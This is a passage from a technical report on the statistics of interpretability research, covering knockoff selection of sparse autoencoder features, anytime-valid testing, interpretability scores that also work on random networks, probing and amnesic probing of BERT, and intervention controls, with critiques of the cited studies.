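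A researcher can also combine a correction for multiple comparisons with held-out data. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected features with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on 7,063 prompts and made all later measurements on another 1,755. They warn that neither step establishes what a feature does in the network.

### Knockoffs

A feature that fires on exclamation marks may be associated with sentiment only because enthusiastic reviewers use them, but it would still pass both corrections. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tried a method that tests a stricter null hypothesis, that a feature adds no information about the label once the values of all the other features are known. Emmanuel Candès and colleagues developed the method, called Model-X knockoffs, which gives each feature a synthetic counterpart,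 or knockoff, that resembles it but was made without using the labels.

Enkhbayar used 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews and a dictionary of 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia-70M. He kept the 512 features with the highest average activity, because the method needs more sentences than features. He chose them without using the labels, so the selection did not leak label information, but it discarded rare features that might be informative.

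Let $X$ be the table of feature values, with 4,096 rows and 512 columns, after subtracting each column's average. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the columns. The knockoffs are

$$\tilde{X} = X(I - \Sigma^{-1}S) + UC,$$

where $S$ is a diagonal matrix with the same number $s$ in every position, $U$ is random normal noise, and $C$ scales the noise so that the knockoffs have the covariance $\Sigma$ too. Each knockoff is therefore partly a mixture of the real features and partly fresh noise. It has the same variance as its original and the same covariance with every other feature. Only its covariance with its own original is lower, by $s$.

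He then fitted one logistic regression to all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and compared each feature's weight with its knockoff's:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|.$$

If a feature adds nothing, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, and $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with $W_j$ at or below $-t$ is therefore an estimate of how many useless features have $W_j$ at or above $t$. The selection rule takes the smallest $t$ for which

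$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1,$$

and keeps every feature with $W_j \ge t$. The threshold came out at 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features survived. At most 11 features can have had a $W_j$ of −0.158 or lower, because with 12 the ratio would have been 13/129, just above 0.1.

This procedure remains valid when features are strongly correlated, but it has less power. The number $s$ cannot be larger than twice the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, which is close to zero when some features nearly duplicate others. The knockoffs are then almost identical to the original features, so even an informative feature is hard to distinguish from its knockoff.

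The more serious difficulty is that the guarantee holds only if knockoffs and originals are interchangeable in every respect, which the formula ensures only when the features follow a joint normal distribution. Sparse autoencoder features do not, because they are never negative and usually zero. For example, the feature with the third-highest $W_j$ fired on only 5% of the sentences, while its knockoff would be nonzero on practically all of them. Enkhbayar acknowledges the normal approximation in the abstract but elsewhere promises control of false discoveries without assuming normality. The 10% limit is therefore approximate, and nobody knows how good the approximation is. He could find out by generating artificial labels from a known set of features and counting the false selections.

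Some of his conclusions also go beyond what the method can show. He infers that about 75% of the features carry no information about sentiment, but a feature may fail the test because its signal is too weak to detect. As evidence of clear separation, he reports that the average $W_j$ of the selected features is 5.4 times the average size of $W_j$ among the rest. But he selected those features for their high $W_j$, which guarantees some separation, and even the top quarter of pure normal noise would give a ratio of about 2. He also reports 77.4% accuracy, measured on the sentences used for fitting. Testing the 129 features on a few thousand held-out sentences would have been a better check than either the ratio or the accuracy.

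Even a valid selection applies only to the dictionary that was searched. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several dictionaries on the same network from different random starting points. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the network's performance had no counterpart in a second dictionary, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. They trace this to a single direction, which contains up to 99.9% of the variation in some networks' activations and which each dictionary rebuilds from different features. When they removed that direction before training the dictionaries, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred across dictionaries in the affected models.

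### Testing while the data come in

Text is easy to obtain, so a researcher whose feature is not quite significant after 1,000 reviews may be tempted to run another 1,000 and test again. Neuroscientists rarely face this temptation. An ordinary p-value does not account for repeated testing. If the researcher tests at ten equally spaced points, the p-value for an unrelated feature has about a 19% chance of falling below 0.05 at least once. With unlimited tests, it eventually will.

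Several researchers have proposed interpretability tests, based on e-values, that remain valid however often someone checks the results. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so it then has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. A researcher can build one by betting. She starts with a capital of 1 and, whenever the feature fires on a new review, stakes a fifth of her capital on the review being positive. Her capital is multiplied by 1.2 if she is right and by 0.8 if she is wrong. If half of such reviews are positive, the bet is fair, and the probability that her capital *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%, so she can stop whenever she likes. If 70% of them are positive, her capital grows by about 6% per review and reaches 20 after about 50 reviews.

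This solves the problem of repeated looks but not that of many features, as *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) points out for particle physics. A Bonferroni correction for 16,000 features raises the required capital to 320,000. Reaching that takes about 210 reviews on which the feature fires, four times as many as for a single feature, which is feasible with text.

In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, presented at ICML in 2026, Khera builds such a running bet for each feature from experiments that switch the feature off, then applies a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values. This version selects the $k$ features with the largest e-values, where $k$ is the largest number for which all of those e-values are at least $m/(kq)$. It limits the false discovery rate under any correlation between features without dividing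 $q$ by 10, as the ordinary procedure would require.

Confidence intervals can also permit constant checking. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives formulas for intervals around the average of any score between 0 and 1. With a sample size fixed in advance, 738 trials are enough for a margin of 0.05. The paper's simplest interval that permits constant checking needs about 4,200. A version based on betting, which makes use of low variation in the scores, reduced the number of trials needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in the paper's experiments.

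### Explanations that also work on random networks

When a language model writes a description of a feature, researchers usually check it by testing how well it predicts when the feature fires. In simulation scoring, a language model reads the description and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token of some passages. In detection scoring, it predicts which passages make the feature fire. In fuzzing, it reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. All three are forms of held-out prediction, so a false description should score badly.

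In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (accepted for ICLR 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good score shows that a feature reflects something the network learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three kinds of untrained counterpart: Pythia before training, and versions with new random weights of the same overall magnitude, either with or without the trained embeddings. As a control, they also fed the trained network random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no token had a consistent meaning. They scored 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder by fuzzing, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as both explainer and judge.

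In the largest model, the curves for the trained and untrained networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The paper gives individual scores for 16 randomly chosen features from each network, two from every fourth layer. Their AUROCs average 0.85 for the trained network and 0.84 for the untrained one.

The explanations were correct. One feature of a network with entirely random weights fired on "vegetables", and the explanation that it did so scored 0.96. Tokens remain distinct even in a random network, so a sparse autoencoder can find features for single tokens, and these are easy to describe and predict. As with probes, accurate prediction was therefore not evidence that the network had learned anything.

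Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the networks when they measured how widely each feature's firing was spread over different tokens, on a scale where 0 means a single token. From layer 12 of the largest model onwards, the printed features average 0.47 for the trained network and 0.08 for the untrained one. Some features of the trained network also fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, which supports the view that sparse autoencoders do find learned concepts. Heap and colleagues do not deny this. They object to average scores, and their objection applies mainly to larger models, since the gap between trained and random networks was wider in the small ones.

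### Scoring an explanation without reading it

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found another weakness in these scores. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small in which each passage is 17 tokens long and centred on the token where the feature fires most strongly. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without reading the description, gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979 over 500 random features, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. The website did not store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from its code, but a rule that uses only the number of marks does almost as well (0.969) and depends less on the reconstruction. OpenAI's simulation benchmark has a similar flaw because it lists the passages with the strongest firing first. Predicting activity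 on the first five gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4.

So a high score on such data does not necessarily mean that a description is good. But real scorers may not exploit these shortcuts. In the few cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the language models seldom followed it. The control in Heap and colleagues' study also suggests that scorers do not rely on such shortcuts, because a judge that relied on how the test was built would have scored well on the control too.

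Chen also built passages without the position cue by cutting ordinary text at random places. On these, one commercial model reached a correlation of 0.331 using the real descriptions and 0.013 using descriptions shuffled among features. An open model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.194 and 0.019. Descriptions therefore carry information about when features fire, though less than scores on the stored passages suggest. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) report in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that descriptions also tend to be too broad. The description "words about food" would pass a test against random text even if the feature fired only on vegetables, so the test should include passages about other food.

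### Do the features beat a plain probe?

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a network works with, a probe built from a few of their features should do well, especially with little training data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the classes in the training data and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied to the full activations.

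For each task, they used validation data to choose one method and then scored it on the test data. They did this twice, once with the autoencoder probes among the options and once without. With ample data, the autoencoder probes scored best on validation in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them slightly lowered average test performance. The autoencoder probes also brought no overall gain when data were scarce or unbalanced. Compared directly with plain logistic regression, they generally did no better when labels were noisy or test texts were altered.

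Some earlier enthusiasm for autoencoder probes was due to the choice of baseline. Probes that used only a text's last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the probes could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, but the baselines were still limited to the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the baselines use all the tokens too, the figure dropped to 8.7%.

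A feature's good held-out score can mislead. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, because it responded mainly to the English words. Another distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but fired mostly on punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

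Comparisons with random dictionaries have produced mixed results. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with one part frozen at random values came within 3–8% of fully trained ones when a probe could use five features. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which predicts the outcomes of clinical trials, reports results more favourable to trained autoencoders. Its features detected 58 expert-annotated attributes with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.5, compared with 19 for a random dictionary and 5 for single neurons. On one task, 46% of its features had a concept name that passed a verification test, compared with 20% of random directions. In a harder version, the figures were 25% and 4%. The partly frozen autoencoders were probably a tougher comparison than random directions because their other parts were still trained.

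These results suggest that the features are easier to name than other directions but no better at prediction. Features that are easy to name can still help someone who does not yet know which concept to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed a feature that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, even though a standard grammar dataset labelled many of them as correct. They read those sentences and became convinced that the labels were often wrong. When three language models voted on 1,000 examples, the result differed from the dataset's label for a quarter of them. On the mislabelled sentences, this one feature was more accurate than a logistic regression on the full activations. They later found that the logistic regression could also have led them to the errors, but they had not thought to look for errors until they noticed the feature.

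## Does either standard show that the network uses the concept?

Suppose a sentiment probe trained on BERT's activations passes every check described so far. It predicts the sentiment of whole reviews it has not seen, does better than the same probe on random networks, and still works when length and vocabulary are balanced. BERT may still use none of the information the probe reads when filling in a missing word. Neither a p-value nor a held-out accuracy can rule this out, because researchers calculate both from activations and labels without changing anything in the network.

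### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists who decode something from brain activity often conclude that the brain represents it. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that the "decoder's dictum", the claim that successful decoding is strong evidence about what the activity represents, is false. By a representation they mean a state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information, so they are asking whether the brain uses the decoded information, in this report's sense of "uses".

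The argument for the dictum assumes that if the brain stores information in a pattern across many neurons, later neurons must be able to extract it. A linear classifier stands in for those later neurons because a neuron could plausibly compute the same kind of weighted sum. Researchers already distrust nonlinear classifiers for this purpose, since a powerful one can extract information that no neuron could. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers have a similar problem, because they exploit any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

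Their best evidence comes from the primary visual cortex (V1), where neurons that prefer the same line orientation sit together in columns. A classifier can tell from an fMRI scan which way a striped pattern was tilted, even though a typical voxel is too coarse to resolve the columns. Researchers still dispute why this works. Each voxel may happen to contain slightly more columns of one kind, V1's map of the visual field may favour some orientations, or the classifier may pick up responses to the edges of the picture. So even though V1 is known to represent orientation, the classifier may be using other information.

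Motion is a harder case for the dictum. Most cells in the brain area MT+ are tuned to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Yet when Seymour and colleagues decoded motion direction from both areas, their accuracy was 86% with V1 and 65% with MT+. Ranking the areas by accuracy would wrongly suggest that V1 is the more specialised for motion. Wang and colleagues later found that V1 and its neighbours have a bias in how they respond to different directions, which MT+ lacks, and this seems to explain the difference in accuracy.

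Ritchie and colleagues consider the objection that no careful scientist believes the dictum, and answer it with examples from influential papers and reviews. They also consider whether it might hold for the areas where decoding works best, but the motion result contradicts this. Poor decoding is also weak evidence that an area does not represent something. Single-cell recordings show that some areas of the macaque brain strongly represent the identity of faces, but researchers who scanned those areas could not decode it.

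The third objection is that decoding can be tied to behaviour. In one experiment, people judged shapes while researchers decoded the shape's category from two brain areas. Decoding from one area worked equally well on correct and incorrect trials, while decoding from the other worked only on correct trials. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as useful evidence but don't think it is enough, because an area can hold information that merely correlates with what drives the behaviour. They prefer a psychological model that uses the arrangement of activity patterns to predict behaviour in detail. For example, people categorise an object faster when its activity pattern lies further from the classifier's boundary.

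Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) put more weight on linear decoding. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, they say it indicates that a downstream neuron with enough of the right inputs could read out the information. This claim is weaker than the dictum and fits artificial networks better than brains. Part of the trouble in V1 is that the scanner records a blurred, indirect version of what neurons receive. A probe on BERT reads the same numbers that the next layer receives, so if a weighted sum of them predicts sentiment, the next layer could compute that sum, though whether it does is still an open question.

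### Properties that a task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task that a particular property could not help them solve, then used a probe to look for that property. The networks judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One version of the training data contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer.

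The probe could still predict tense from a recurrent network trained only on the past tense. On sentences in both tenses, where guessing would be right half the time, its accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when the same network was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar.

Much of this information came from the word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. In networks that started with random vectors and learned them during the task, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But accuracy was still almost the same whether or not tense could help with the task.

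The control was imperfect because the automatic method that sorted sentences by tense agreed with existing labels only 89% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem by using an artificial task. They trained networks to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe was less accurate on networks with fewer units, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when they have room for it.

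These probes predicted held-out data, and with enough test sentences any significance test would reject the hypothesis that their accuracy was at chance. Both standards correctly showed that the property was decodable, but they could not show that using it would not help the network perform its task.

### Removing a concept from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a concept by removing it from the activations. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then removed the direction it used. For a probe with weights $w$, this means replacing each activation $h$ with

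$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w,$$

so that $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every token. Other directions may still carry the property, so they trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and continued until a probe could do almost no better than always guessing the commonest label. They then gave the altered activations to BERT's final step, which predicts the word.

Removing hundreds of directions would probably damage BERT regardless of what information they carried, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions and compared the damage. The table shows their results for words that were visible in BERT's input. Before any removal, BERT predicted these words correctly 94% of the time.

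| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
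| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that a probe can read but the final step does not seem to depend on. The probe beat guessing by about 25 points, but removing what it read did no harm. Parts of speech did matter, since without the 12-tag version BERT often replaced grammatical words with nouns and verbs, such as "rotate" for "and". In a separate test on hidden words, its accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

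The control experiment by Elazar and colleagues gives little support for another of their conclusions, that grammatical relations are important for predicting words. Removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy by 82 points, and removing the probes' directions lowered it by 87. When the word was hidden, as it is in BERT's training, accuracy fell to 4.67% in both cases. Under the paper's own rule, an equal drop from removing random directions means there is no evidence that the network uses these relations.

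They report that a probe's accuracy was unrelated to a property's importance, with a rank correlation of 0.085 across the six properties. But with only six properties, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the test had little chance of finding a relationship. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because a single clear counterexample is enough to show that decodable information may go unused.

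The method is also less reliable for concepts stored in more than one form. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of the information, with accuracies only 6 to 13 points below normal. The removal eliminated only what a linear probe could read at that layer, and later layers rebuilt the information from what remained. A network may therefore still use a concept even when removing it this way has no effect on the output.

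The opposite mistake is also possible, because a probe may use anything that correlates with the label, and removing the probe's directions removes those correlates too. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the altered model and retrained its last step. Performance recovered fully for four of the six properties when words were visible and for the 12-tag version of part of speech, but not for grammatical relations. The full recoveries suggest that the removal did little other damage, though retraining with extra information raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been removed.

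### Interventions need controls and new data too

An intervention tests whether the network uses the concept, and both statistical standards still apply to the result. Almost any edit to an activation will change the output a little, so with enough text, nearly every direction will have a statistically significant effect when tested against exactly zero, just as nearly every number in BERT correlates with sentiment. It is more informative to compare the effect with that of a similar-sized edit unrelated to the concept. A researcher who picks the feature with the largest effect has to measure that effect again on new prompts.

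Random directions are a fairly weak control. Activations may vary more along the directions a probe finds than along random ones, in which case removing the probe's directions would change the activations more. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) uses stricter controls, with features matched on how often and how strongly they fire.

The study warns generally that a description can pass a test and still contain no information. Its most extreme example comes from physics, where researchers look for a simplified description of a system that predicts its own future. A description that turns every state into zero predicts its own future perfectly, and it passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. It failed every time on a separate test of whether it preserved anything measurable about the system.

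For language models, the study trained sparse autoencoders on four layers of two Pythia models. It defined each feature's concept as the next token whose frequency rose by the largest factor when the feature fired. A feature passed this descriptive test if that factor was more than four. Sixteen deliberately meaningless features, including random directions and scrambled copies of real features, all failed. They were easy to reject because none had a factor above 1.2, even though some were made from real features with factors over 100.

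The researchers then took the 150 highest-scoring features from each layer and subtracted each one's contribution from the activations. If a feature matters specifically for its concept, this should make the model worse at predicting that token than at predicting others. They measured

$$S = \frac{\Delta L_{\text{concept}} - \Delta L_{\text{other}}}{\text{standard error of the difference}},$$

where $\Delta L$ is the increase in the model's prediction error, and counted a feature as supported if $S$ was above 1.96 and $\Delta L_{\text{concept}}$ was positive. Of the 600 features, 195 could not be compared, nearly all because their token was too rare in the test text. Among the other 405, 45% were supported, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 29 to 58 points.

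The descriptive test was therefore informative, but more than half of the features that passed it failed the intervention. The exact number depends on several choices. Counting the features with rare tokens as failures would lower the share supported to 31%. Of the rare-token features, 118 shared the token "send" from "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in one article and never in the test text. The researchers also changed several parts of the analysis after seeing an earlier result, though the gap between features and controls was large both times.

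The 45% also depends on the amount of text, because $S$ is a test statistic against zero and grows with the sample size. A feature whose true effect gives an average $S$ of 1 on the study's 240 test sequences would average 2 on 960. With more text, the share of supported features would probably rise even though no feature had become more important. Comparing the size of $\Delta L_{\text{concept}} - \Delta L_{\text{other}}$ with the same difference for the controls would avoid this problem.

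To check whether the intervention could detect a real effect, the study also removed the direction that most directly raises the score of the concept's token. In the smaller Pythia model, the test detected 90% of these positive controls and supported 40% of the ordinary features. In the larger model, removing the direction often hurt other tokens more than the intended one, in 93% of cases at one layer, so a failed test there is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the feature. Even in the smaller model, the 90% may overstate the test's sensitivity, because these directions should have unusually strong effects.

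The researchers also switched features on where they were normally inactive. This helped the model predict the feature's token for 65% of the 405 features, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the removal test. Overall, 30% of the features passed neither test. But the study had no matched controls for switching features on, so nobody knows how many unrelated features would also have passed.

### Why correlations cannot settle the effect of an edit

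Guo and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, explain why even unlimited observation may not be enough to show what a network uses. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are equal on every text, and the network's output is simply $x_2$. A regression on $x_1$ predicts the output perfectly on any amount of held-out text, and its p-value can be arbitrarily small. Yet raising $x_1$ by 1 would not change the output, although the regression's coefficient of 1 suggests that the output would also rise by 1. A network whose output was $x_1$ would produce exactly the same data, so no analysis of those data could distinguish the two networks.

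Their general result extends this to larger activations. Researchers can learn from ordinary prompts how the output varies, but only along the directions in which the activations vary. If an edit moves an activation in some other direction, the data are compatible with any effect, positive or negative, unless the researcher makes further assumptions about the network. This limit mattered in the study, which compared prompts in groups of at most eleven. The differences among eleven activations span at most ten of the thousands of possible directions, and nearly all of a typical edit lay outside those ten.

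Someone with access to the network can escape this problem by calculating the effect directly. Let $F(h)$ be the output, such as the log-probability of an answer, and let $\Delta$ be the edit to the activation. For a small edit, the average effect is approximately

$$\alpha = \text{average of } \Delta \cdot \nabla F(h),$$

where the gradient $\nabla F(h)$ lists how fast the output changes with each number in the activation. A computer can obtain it with one backward pass per prompt, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights. Neuroscientists have no equivalent for a brain.

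Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with the effects implied by linear probes, using sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2, two Gemma models and a Llama model. The tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing arithmetic. For features chosen by a standard observational method, the median effect was only 3–5% as large as the probe's coefficient. The gradient estimate almost exactly matched the measured results of small edits, but it became unreliable for very large edits, such as five times the feature's highest observed activation.

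They also removed features one at a time. When a removal changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the probe because it read only the last token. Many features fired only on earlier tokens, so the probe predicted no change when they were removed, and the study counted that as wrong. Probes that averaged over tokens missed fewer of these effects but still overstated their size overall.

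Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that the observational method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, so it shows only that a lower-ranked feature can have a larger effect. On new prompts, sets of features chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in every combination of model and task. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the observational method from the Turkish example in three of the four models.

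A large effect on the answer does not show that a feature stands for a particular concept. For example, removing a feature that fires on every sentence might greatly change the answer about Turkey. *Null Controls* tests whether an effect is specific to a concept, while Guo and colleagues ask how large the effect is. A claim that the network uses the concept needs evidence on both.

### When two pathways do the same job

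Even a well-controlled removal can miss a component's role if another component can take over. This happens in the toy network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, where units $A$ and $B$ both copy the input $X$ and the output is $Y = A \text{ or } B$. A probe can read $X$ perfectly from either unit, but setting either one alone to 0 does not change the output. A researcher who tested them one at a time might conclude that the network used neither, although setting both to 0 makes the output wrong whenever $X$ is 1.

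"Only $A$ matters" and "only $B$ matters" both fit every ordinary output, and choosing the simplest explanation would leave a tie between them. The table shows how interventions rule both out:

| Intervention | Actual output | If only A mattered | If only B mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 |

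Only the explanation that includes both units matches every row. Adding interventions can shrink the set of explanations that fit exactly, but never enlarge it. In a real network, it is hard to know which interventions to try, because a backup may operate on only some inputs. A researcher could remove features in pairs, but a dictionary of 16,000 features has about 128 million pairs, so testing them all would bring back the multiple-comparisons problem on a much larger scale.

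Large networks do show this kind of compensation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work on the "hydra effect", in which removing a seemingly important component doesn't change a model's behaviour because other components make up for it. In image networks, *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports that removing the units most selective for a class reduced performance only slightly, and sometimes not at all. Redundancy could explain such results, but a simpler possibility is that the networks never relied much on those units.

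Interventions can also make a component look more important than it is. Replacing part of an activation may switch on a pathway that stays inactive on ordinary text, so the output changes even though the network does not normally use that part. A sufficiently flexible search for an algorithm that matches a network's responses to interventions can succeed even on a network with random weights, so causal explanations need comparisons with random networks as much as probes do. When several explanations fit the results of every intervention a researcher has tried, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. In the two-unit network, before anyone had set a unit to 1 or 0, that would have meant reporting that either pathway is sufficient, without choosing between them.
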